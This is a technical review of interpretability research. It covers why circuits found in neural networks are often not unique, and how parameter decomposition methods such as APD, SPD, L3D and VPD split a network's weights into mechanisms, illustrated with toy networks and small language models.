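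The same test also helps locate "both" in the network. Suppose both inputs are on in the full network, and we replace $t_1$ alone with its value from a run with both inputs off. The algorithm should now output 1, since "both" has become false, but $t_2$ keeps $y$ at 0. If we replace $t_1$ and $t_2$ together, the output is 1 as predicted. The interchange test therefore assigns "both" to the pair, even though a circuit needs only one of them.

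### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network also computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those with zero error. For each one, they listed the ways to assign logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons so that each gate followed from the gates feeding into it. They also tested two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons with perfect interchange accuracy.

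| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with zero error |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both candidates matched the network perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm's steps | 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms |

In a second network trained on XOR, they tested all 56 formulas that compute XOR within a fixed depth, and four of them matched.

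These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. One circuit in the second network has 24 interpretations, but some differ only in what the last gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs, like the two readings of the last step above. Others differ because one neuron can be read as either of two gates, depending on the cutoff. Two of the four matching formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons for the same distinctions and differ only in which value counts as true.

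Some of the ambiguity is real, though. In that network, "at least one" could be located in either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. The interchange test had ruled out splitting the pair in the hand-made example, but here both locations passed it.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only fairly sparse circuits.

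Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to four, and then levelled off. A network with less spare capacity has less room for duplicate circuits. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which perform many tasks, but they also have many more components.

A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 circuits with zero error in its last layers alone. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can connect to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

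Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A difference in location matters to someone who wants to delete a behaviour, because they need to know every place that can produce it. But someone who wants to know which values an agent has may not care whether $t_1$ or $t_2$ does a job that both can do.

### Circuits for one task in GPT-2

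Many studies of circuits in language models use indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this with everything else set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with only 20 without the penalty.

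Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in normal operation, but one of their own measurements makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The rest of the model still contained all of the second circuit's edges except the 96 it shares with the first. If the second circuit were a spare, like $t_2$, the model should have kept working. Either the shared edges are crucial or edges outside the second circuit interfere with it. A search through so many subsets might also find one that gets the right answer in a way the intact model doesn't.

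The shared edges seem to matter. Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues found three that form a path from the input to the output. With everything else removed, the model still chooses correctly 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model barely lowers its accuracy, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from their search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

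But it did find good circuits without the three edges once the task was split into sentences where the right name comes first and sentences where it comes second. So the core is indispensable if the task counts as one behaviour, but not if it counts as two. The same could be true of "visit a friend" if an analyst treated visits to each friend as a separate behaviour.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the standard for success. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every next token. Chen and colleagues think the higher figure misleadingly suggests stability. It may instead mean a circuit has fewer alternatives when it has to reproduce more of what the model does, as in the networks trained on several gates.

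Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits with little overlap. It assumes that two such sets of edges exist with nearly the same effect on the output, and shows that both then preserve accuracy. They argue that such pairs must exist because the number of possible subsets is enormous, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often do, while Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that his circuits do not.

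Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model reads five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the model's training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

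The circuits looked specialised. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for rare words, and in the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined edges on average. To test whether the edges found in only one condition helped that condition specifically, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition the edges came from. Circuits also worked about equally well on a fresh sample of words from the same band, with 99% to 102% of their original accuracy, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of edges recurred across all three extractions from a band.

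To check that their tests could detect circuits that were not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. This makes the result for copying more convincing. However, the copying circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

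Mahale varied the method used to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the task of choosing the right name. He tested combinations of seven choices that a competent analyst might make: how to score edges, what to put in place of ablated activations, how to corrupt the inputs, how to measure success, where to set the threshold, how to phrase the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

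Mahale summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly used, like one a company might file with a regulator. Two random combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. Early layers were dominant in 48% of the circuits and late layers in 44%. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size by their layers alone, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but analysts using different settings would still often disagree about where the behaviour happens.

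| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| Task | Copying a word | Choosing the right name |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Seven choices of method and prompt |
| Average shared edges | 37% to 79% | 14% |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93% (four larger models) | 60% |

The last row is the proportion of examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong. It is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the circuits are. If each of two circuits is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

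$$
p^2 + (1-p)^2.
$$

For the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, so we would expect them to agree about 79% to 92% of the time even if their errors were independent. The 78% to 93% agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence of a shared computation. Their transfer tests are much stronger evidence.

Mahale measures agreement between circuits with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two circuits agree only as often as their accuracy predicts and 1 if they always agree. His circuits scored 0.015. He concludes that they can't be samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

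That conclusion is too strong for the sample as a whole, because many of the circuits barely do the task. A third of them have only ten edges, and accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as circuits grew. Two circuits that perform near chance will agree about half the time, which is not evidence of how the model chooses a name. But kappa was below 0.05 at every size, so weak circuits don't fully explain the low agreement. For the most accurate circuits, kappa depends on the few examples they get wrong. Two circuits might share their main computation and fail on different sentences because each search removed different supporting edges.

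The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the method fixed, required circuits to be reasonably faithful, and found that changing the words did not change the computation. Mahale held the task fixed and showed that changing the method changes both the circuit and the examples it gets right. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results also depend partly on the method. When they replaced ablated activations with zeros instead of resampling them, accuracy in their larger models fell to near chance. A better comparison would take only the accurate circuits from a grid like Mahale's and test whether one circuit's intermediate activations can replace another's. Mahale plans to run a smaller grid on one of the Pythia models, but it will use the same measures.

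### Confidence and the number of alternatives

Other studies look for neurons that change a model's answer when altered. Yavuz asked three small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this case Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while altering 12 random neurons did so in none.

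A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the answer rarely required the full group. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured by the margin between the scores of the right and the intermediate answer. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. He chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers are tentative, but simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose altering any of four neurons lowers the margin by 2 and the effects add up. If the margin is 3, altering any two neurons changes the answer, so the first two and the last two are alternatives. If the margin is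 5, changing the answer takes three neurons, and any two groups of three overlap. Whether there is a unique set thus depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer, even if each neuron's effect stays the same.

These subsets are not circuits in the earlier sense, because Yavuz tested whether they could overturn an answer, not whether they could produce it without the rest of the model. He also chose the 12 neurons himself, and others outside the group might work as well. The result is mainly a reason for caution about claims that a particular group of neurons is responsible for an answer.

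### When interchangeable circuits are one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery methods sample from a class of equivalent circuits. On this view, repeated searches that find different edges are returning different samples of the same mechanism.

This is right for $t_1$ and $t_2$. They do the same job, so an analyst who treats them as one part, "the detector for both inputs", gets the same description from either circuit. That description is unique, unlike the circuits, but coarser because it doesn't specify which unit is in use.

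The reply also works fairly well for copying. To copy, language models can use some attention heads that mark each word with the one before it, and others, called induction heads, that use these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy what followed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such heads concentrated among the edges that all conditions shared. In the largest model, those edges alone recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, but including edges shared by at least three of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. Interchange interventions also showed that activations from one frequency band could replace those from another. "Find the earlier phrase and copy what followed" therefore seems to describe one mechanism, though the edges that carry it can vary somewhat.

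The reply fails if "equivalent" means only that the circuits give the same outputs. Change the small network so that its hidden units are

$$
s = \text{ReLU}(A+B), \quad t = \text{ReLU}(A+B-1), \quad d_1 = \text{ReLU}(A-B), \quad d_2 = \text{ReLU}(B-A),
$$

with $y = s - 2t + d_1 + d_2$. The circuit of $s$ and $t$ computes XOR by counting how many inputs are on. The circuit of $d_1$ and $d_2$ computes it by comparing them. They share no units and agree on all four inputs, so every test of accuracy or agreement on those inputs would class them as equivalent. If both inputs are set to ½, however, the first circuit gives $y = 1$ and the second gives $y = 0$.

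We could still group both circuits into a single class containing everything in the network that computes XOR. That class is unique only because we define it by the behaviour, regardless of how the network produces it. In an agent, the difference between circuits could matter a great deal. One circuit might lead the agent to visit Anna because it recognises her, and another because it recognises her house. Both would send the agent to the same place throughout training, but to different places after Anna moved.

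Interchangeable circuits therefore count as one mechanism only if their intermediate steps can replace one another and the circuits still agree on inputs unlike those used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues have evidence of this kind for copying. Mahale compared only which answers his circuits got right when choosing a name, so those circuits could be variants of one mechanism or several separate mechanisms.

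Requiring the smallest circuit doesn't settle these cases. $t_1$ and $t_2$ remain tied, and so do the counting and comparing circuits, which use two units each. Counting constants as well would break the second tie, since $t$ needs one and the others don't, but the number of constants doesn't measure how much the network relies on either circuit. Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different account. A stricter test would require that the parts outside a circuit can be removed in any combination. It would reject the comparing circuit, because removing $t$ but keeping $s$ gives the wrong output when both inputs are on, but it would still leave $t_1$ and $t_2$ tied.

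## Decomposing the parameters of toy networks

A search for circuits starts from units the researcher has chosen. If those units are whole neurons, the search can't separate two mechanisms that share a neuron. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed learning the units too, by splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. They tested this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), on toy networks, where researchers have a good idea of what the mechanisms are.

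### Why decompose weights

A network's mechanisms produce its activations. Training stores everything the network learns in its weights, so Braun and colleagues look for the mechanisms there.

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights as one long vector, $\theta^*$. The zero vector implements nothing, $\theta^*$ implements everything the network does, and a mechanism is a vector with the same number of entries that implements part of it. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but they still form a single vector. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but removing the vector doesn't change the output on other inputs.

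Working with weights also limits feature splitting, because the parts have a fixed total. Take a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged, and suppose its inputs always lie along one of three directions of length one, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, set 120 degrees apart. An SAE could have one latent for each direction and reconstruct every input perfectly. The matching pieces of the weights would be $v_1v_1^\top$, $v_2v_2^\top$ and $v_3v_3^\top$. Each returns its own direction unchanged, but together they sum to 1.5 times the identity matrix. If we shrink them by a third, the sum is right but each piece returns only two thirds of its input. No other three rank-one pieces would work either. (A rank-one piece that returns its own direction unchanged adds 1 to the sum of the diagonal entries, and for this identity matrix that sum is 2.)

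### Three requirements

APD looks for a set of parameter components, $P_1$ to $P_C$, that meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on each input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible, which means few layers and matrices of low rank.

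Faithfulness is stricter than the circuit error, which compares only outputs. Two networks with different weights can have the same outputs, but a set of components can be faithful to at most one of them.

Minimality depends on what "needed" means. Suppose a network consists of a single weight of 2, and someone splits it into 2, 5 and −5. The parts sum to the weight, and the 2 alone reproduces the output. But the 5 and −5 are arbitrary numbers that cancel out. Removing both leaves the weight at 2, but removing only the −5 raises it to 7. Braun and colleagues therefore define a component as inactive only if removing it completely or partly, in any combination with the other inactive components, leaves the output nearly the same.

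There are too many combinations to check, so APD estimates each component's effect instead. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input $x$ and calculate an attribution for each component,

$$
A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2},
$$

where $f_o$ is the $o$-th of the network's $d$ outputs. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes, so its product with $P_c$ estimates the effect of removing the component.

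2. Keep the components with the largest attributions, add them up to get a new set of weights, $\kappa(x)$, and run the network with those weights alone. The researcher sets the average number of components to keep per input.

3. Adjust the components to reduce

$$
\Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_{c} P_c\Big\rVert^2 + \beta\, D\big(f(x,\theta^*), f(x,\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha \sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{l}\lVert P_{c,l}\rVert_p^p .
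$$

The three terms correspond to the three requirements. $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$. The last term raises the singular values of each such part to a power $p$ of at most 1 and adds them up. This sum replaces the rank, which training can't reduce directly because it changes in jumps. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also matched activations inside the network, since the kept components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

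### The description-length argument

Minimality and simplicity come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the description is a list, for each input, of the components in use and the size of their effects. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits. If each rank-one piece of a component needs $\alpha$ bits to record its effect, and component $c$ has total rank $R_c$, the description of one input has length

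$$
\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\big(\log_2 C + \alpha R_c\big).
$$

This formula determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one component. Let $C$ be 1,024, so that a name takes 10 bits, and let $\alpha$ be 8. As separate components, the pieces cost 18 bits when the network uses one of them and 36 when it uses both. As one component they always cost 26. If $q$ is the share of their uses in which both are active, merging them gives the shorter description when

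$$
q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \log_2 C},
$$

which here is about 44%. If $\alpha$ were 32, the threshold would be 76%. Braun and colleagues accordingly say that $\alpha$ controls the resolution of the decomposition, and that at $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original weight vector.

The principle therefore replaces an arbitrary number of parts with an arbitrary level of precision. This helps somewhat, because one number, $\alpha$, now governs every decision about merging, and pieces that the network always uses together merge at any $\alpha$. But two analysts who want different levels of precision could still disagree about whether the same network has one mechanism or two, and both be correct. In the training loss, $\alpha$ becomes the weight on simplicity, which the researcher adjusts by trial and error.

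### APD on networks with known mechanisms

The first test used Elhage and colleagues' toy network for studying superposition, with five features in two dimensions. When only one feature is active, only that feature's column of $W$ matters, so Braun and colleagues took the five columns as the true mechanisms. Standard matrix factorisations can't recover these columns, because they return no more pieces than the matrix's rank, which is two.

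APD found all five. The columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short. For the network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6% too short. The smaller network was harder to decompose, and APD succeeded only after its attribution calculation was adjusted. Braun and colleagues blame interference between features that share so few dimensions.

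In the second toy network, mechanisms share neurons. The network has 100 inputs, each nonzero only 1% of the time, and for each input $x_i$ it should output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. It has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions, so it spreads each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. They gave APD 130 components, because some stop being used during training, and APD learned one component for each of the 100 functions.

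To check these components, they turned on one input at a time and removed a random half of the components. The output barely changed if the component for that input remained, but changed a good deal if that component was removed. This supports the claim that the components can be removed in many combinations. It didn't hold for all of them, though, because some components also helped compute a second function.

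The problem came partly from the number of components APD kept. Inputs have one active feature on average. APD spread some functions over several components when it kept an average of 1.28 per input, but when it kept an average of 1, more components each contained two whole functions. Restricting every component to rank one within each layer largely fixed the problem, but a researcher would have to know that rank one was right.

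Braun and colleagues then divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, with weights in both layers, although more components than before covered two functions. The penalty on rank works against components that span layers, because a computation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank, and so count as less simple, than the same computation done in one.

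APD did worst on a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. The network computes four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons, so a person could separate the mechanisms by following the connections. Small changes in APD's settings led to very different results. They present one cherry-picked run out of many, and even in that run some weights ended up in the wrong component.

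The settings mattered in the other tests too. The weight on simplicity ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments, and APD often needed extensive tuning before it found the right answer. Braun and colleagues could tell when to stop tuning because they knew what answer to look for. Someone decomposing an unfamiliar network would have several candidate answers and no known answer to compare them with. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with the larger toy networks, which is a reason to hope that the sensitivity is partly a result of the smaller networks having so few dimensions.

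### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Three of the same researchers soon replaced the parts of APD that caused most of this trouble. Their method, SPD, differs from APD in three main ways (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*).

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, $u_cv_c^\top$, and there can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns. Because each subcomponent is rank-one, SPD needs no penalty for simplicity. The subcomponents also take less memory than APD's components, each of which is as large as the whole network. The analyst later groups subcomponents that are active together into full parameter components, which may span several layers.

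SPD also learns how much each subcomponent matters. A very small network uses how far the layer's input extends along $v_c$ to predict a causal importance, $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1. The researcher no longer has to decide how many components to keep.

Finally, SPD tests these predictions by partial ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by

$$
m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,
$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, and one with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5%. The loss adds up the error in the sum of the weights, the change in output under these random masks, and a penalty $\beta_3\sum_c g_c(x)^p$ on importance. A further term masks one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.

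SPD's random masks match the definition of an inactive component much more closely than APD's gradients do. In the network with a single weight of 2, SPD would soon shrink the −5 without shrinking the 5, and the output would be wrong. To prevent this, SPD would have to give both parts a high importance, which it penalizes more than leaving them out.

| Toy network | APD similarity | APD length | SPD similarity | SPD length |
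|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The lengths are relative to the true columns. SPD recovered the columns almost exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the result held across random seeds for the ordinary superposition networks.

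The networks in the last two rows test the argument about feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the middle of each network. They allowed 20 subcomponents per matrix in the smaller network, and SPD used only two for the identity matrix, the fewest rank-one pieces that can sum to it. The other 18 shrank to almost nothing. An SAE with spare latents would probably have used them, so this is an advantage of SPD, although so far it has been shown only on a very simple matrix.

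APD and SPD divided the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons differently. In the matrix that feeds the neurons, both found one part per function. In the matrix that carries the neurons' results back out, APD found about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were active together whichever input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these subcomponents as a single component of rank 50 that carries all the results at once.

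The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. They now prefer SPD's because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, has less shrinkage and fits theoretical work they had not yet published. They attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen number of components to keep. These are good reasons, but the network was supposed to have a known answer, and the researchers inferred that answer for half of its decomposed weights partly from the method they were testing.

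SPD can also produce a decomposition close to APD's. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on importance too high, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function. Several subcomponents of the input matrix became active for the same function when the penalty was too low. An analyst could tell that the penalty is too high without knowing the mechanisms, because the masked network no longer matches the original's output well. This makes the penalty easier to tune than APD's settings.

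SPD also worked on networks that spread the functions over two or three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. In both networks, SPD found a part for each function and one large component for all the output matrices. The results depended on the random seed, possibly because some starting points are bad. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the subcomponents using what they already knew about the mechanisms, so decomposing an unfamiliar network would require a clustering method.

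### When minimality selects one answer

The 2 × 2 identity matrix can be split into two perpendicular pieces in many ways that are equally faithful and equally simple. If every input lies along one of the axes, the split at 0 degrees is the most minimal, because each input needs only one piece, compared with both pieces for the split at 45 degrees.

SPD's loss turns this count into a cost. Suppose each input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If a piece's contribution to the output has squared length $s$, and its importance is $g$, random ablation produces an average squared error of $s(1-g)^2/3$. Adding a penalty of $\beta g$ and choosing the best $g$ gives a cost of

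$$
F(s) =
\begin{cases}
s/3 & \text{if } s \leq 3\beta/2,\\
\beta - 3\beta^2/(4s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

At an angle $\theta$, the contributions of the two pieces have squared lengths $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total loss is about 0.09 at 0 degrees, 0.13 at 20 degrees and 0.17 at 45 degrees. The axis-aligned pair has the lowest loss, so every run that trains successfully should converge to it, regardless of its seed.

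This works only if the penalty is moderate. Without a penalty, the loss is zero at every angle, because both pieces can keep an importance of 1. If $\beta$ is two thirds or more, the loss is lowest when both pieces have an importance of 0, and the resulting error is again the same at every angle.

Suppose the inputs have length one and are spread evenly round the circle. Rotating the pair of pieces has the same effect on the average loss as rotating all the inputs the other way, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The average loss is therefore the same at every angle, and the angle a run ends at depends on where it started. Because nearly every input needs both pieces, the description-length formula merges them into one component of rank two, which is unique because it is the identity matrix. The data determine that the layer passes a plane through unchanged, but they don't divide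 the plane into two mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the 50 subcomponents of the output matrix need not line up with any particular basis, and that this doesn't matter because the subcomponents are always active together and have the correct sum.

The superposition network with an identity matrix in the middle falls between the two cases. Suppose its five feature directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. A rank-one piece is idle only on inputs perpendicular to the direction it reads, so each of the two pieces can be idle for at most one feature. If we don't require the pieces to be perpendicular to each other, we can choose any two features and make each piece idle on one of them. Minimality thus narrows the choice from infinitely many pairs of pieces to ten, all equally minimal. For inputs with one active feature, both pieces are in use 60% of the time. With 20 components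 to name, the formula merges the two pieces if $\alpha$ is 6 bits and keeps them separate if it is 7. Calling the identity matrix a single mechanism is reasonable here, but it depends on the choice of $\alpha$.

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* applies APD to an identity matrix with evenly spread inputs and points out another difficulty with matrices like this. APD's simplicity penalty depends on scale, so halving all of a component's weights lowers the penalty even though the rank stays the same. A version of the penalty without this flaw seemed to work better in some circumstances.

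### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use a different criterion. Their method, L3D, pairs each input with a random second input and calculates the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the first output towards the second or away from it. L3D then learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, so that a combination of a few of them approximates each gradient.

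L3D drops faithfulness, since its subnetworks don't have to sum to the network's weights. It describes how small changes to the weights would alter the network's behaviour, whereas APD and SPD divide up the existing weights. In a complicated network, the two kinds of description might not have the same parts.

Methods that decompose a network's parameters found similar parts in toy networks. L3D found one subnetwork per feature in the superposition network, with a reconstruction error of 19%. It did the same, with an error of 6.4%, in a harder network where each of ten outputs is a weighted sum of ten inputs and the mechanisms share weights. Chrisman and colleagues also ran L3D on a network trained to square five numbers, allowing it 3, 5, 10 or 15 subnetworks. In each case, it learned subnetworks for single inputs. With three subnetworks, it left out two inputs. With more than five, the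 error fell and a few more subnetworks went unused.

Another toy network decomposed with L3D has 30 inputs in six groups, and the five inputs in each group are always on or off together. L3D was allowed eight subnetworks and used six, one per group. This grouping comes from the inputs, and if they had varied independently, the best decomposition of the same network might have had 30 parts. Subnetworks of rank one also rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as subnetworks of rank five, so the reconstruction error gave little indication of how large each mechanism is.

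### What a known answer can show

These toy networks have separate mechanisms largely because researchers designed them that way. The researchers chose tasks made of independent functions and trained the networks on inputs that each require only a few of those functions. APD and SPD look for parts that are used on some inputs and not on others. The tests therefore show that the methods can find such parts where they exist, but not how common such parts are in networks that nobody designed to have them.

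The simplest tests are easier than they look. Chrisman and colleagues point out that each weight in the original superposition network belongs to only one mechanism, even though the features overlap, and they doubt that this is true of real networks. The network with more functions than neurons is better evidence because its mechanisms share weights, and APD and SPD disagreed on that network.

Braun and colleagues write that if a network does consist of a unique set of mechanisms, their approach can recover it only when those mechanisms add up in the weights and the unused ones can be removed in any combination. They call this assumption parameter linearity. It held approximately in their toy networks, and theories of how networks might compute in superposition suggest that it could hold more widely. Braun and colleagues regard whether it holds in real networks as an open empirical question.

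Researchers using SPD would get some warning if a network had no separate mechanisms. SPD would still return a list of subcomponents, but most would have a high importance on nearly every input, as in the 50-part output matrix. Researchers could see this without knowing the right answer. The toy experiments don't show how often this pattern would appear in a language model, and according to Goodfire, an interpretability company, nobody had applied SPD to a full language model before its own work in 2026.

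## Decomposing the parameters of a small language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a language model they had trained. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but nobody designed its mechanisms or knew in advance what they were. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrix that turns tokens into vectors.

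Adversarial parameter decomposition is abbreviated VPD because APD already referred to another method. It makes two main additions to the loss used in SPD, one to discourage parts that are too narrow and one to discourage parts that are too broad. The number of parts it finds barely changes when the analyst allows more of them, but the parts themselves change a good deal with the random seed.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

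VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned importances. For each token, it predicts which subcomponents the model needs, and the loss rises if scaling down the others changes the output.

SPD shrinks the subcomponents by random amounts. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on language models, it missed serious faults, because the worst combinations could make the reconstruction worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the amounts to make the output as wrong as possible. Training uses both random and adversarial amounts.

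Random and adversarial ablations can produce very different errors. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all 100 present, the shifts cancel. Shrinking each by a random amount typically leaves an error of about 0.03. An adversary that removes only the downward shifts produces an error of 0.5.

This example also shows how an adversary can be too strict. Theories of computation in superposition predict that idle circuits add small errors of this kind, and these errors shouldn't make all 100 subcomponents count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to exploit faults that affect many inputs, not noise on one. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary choose a single amount for each subcomponent and use it on a whole batch of texts.

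VPD also calculates a remainder for each weight matrix, which is the matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. VPD never counts the remainder as needed, so the adversary can remove it too. A further penalty keeps the remainder small.

### Why narrow parts fail the test

In the earlier example of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with inputs of length one at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, an analyst who wants few active parts might make one part $vv^\top$ for each input direction $v$. Each input then needs only its own part, whereas with two parts along the axes, the inputs at 60 and 120 degrees would need both. The three parts again sum to 1.5 times the identity matrix, but a remainder of −½ times the identity now corrects the total.

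Problems begin when other parts stay on. The input (1, 0) extends ½ in the direction of the 60-degree part, so that part adds half of (0.5, 0.87) to the output. The table shows the results for this input, with the 0-degree part always on.

| Also switched on | Output |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | (1, 0) |
| The 60-degree part | (1.25, 0.43) |
| The 120-degree part | (1.25, −0.43) |
| Both parts | (1.5, 0) |
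| The remainder | (0.5, 0) |
| Both parts and the remainder | (1, 0) |

The output is right only in the rows where everything else is off or everything else is on. This decomposition would pass a test that removed all the unneeded parts together, but it fails VPD's test.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an analyst invents a separate part for every text in the training data and adjusts it until it gives the right output on that text. Such a decomposition is a lookup table, with one active part per text and no information about how the model works. It fails because the parts for other texts interfere when they are switched on.

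They also justify the strict test by saying that it lets analysts combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's output on one text, and another set explains its output on a second text. If unneeded parts are harmless in any combination, switching on both sets gives nearly the right output on both texts. An analyst could then build an account of the whole model from accounts of single texts. In the example with three directions, the parts for 0 and 60 degrees each explain one input, but together they give the wrong output on both.

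### Why broad parts need a separate penalty

The adversary does nothing to prevent overly broad parts, because if two parts can each be removed safely, so can their sum. The requirement that subcomponents have rank one doesn't always prevent them either.

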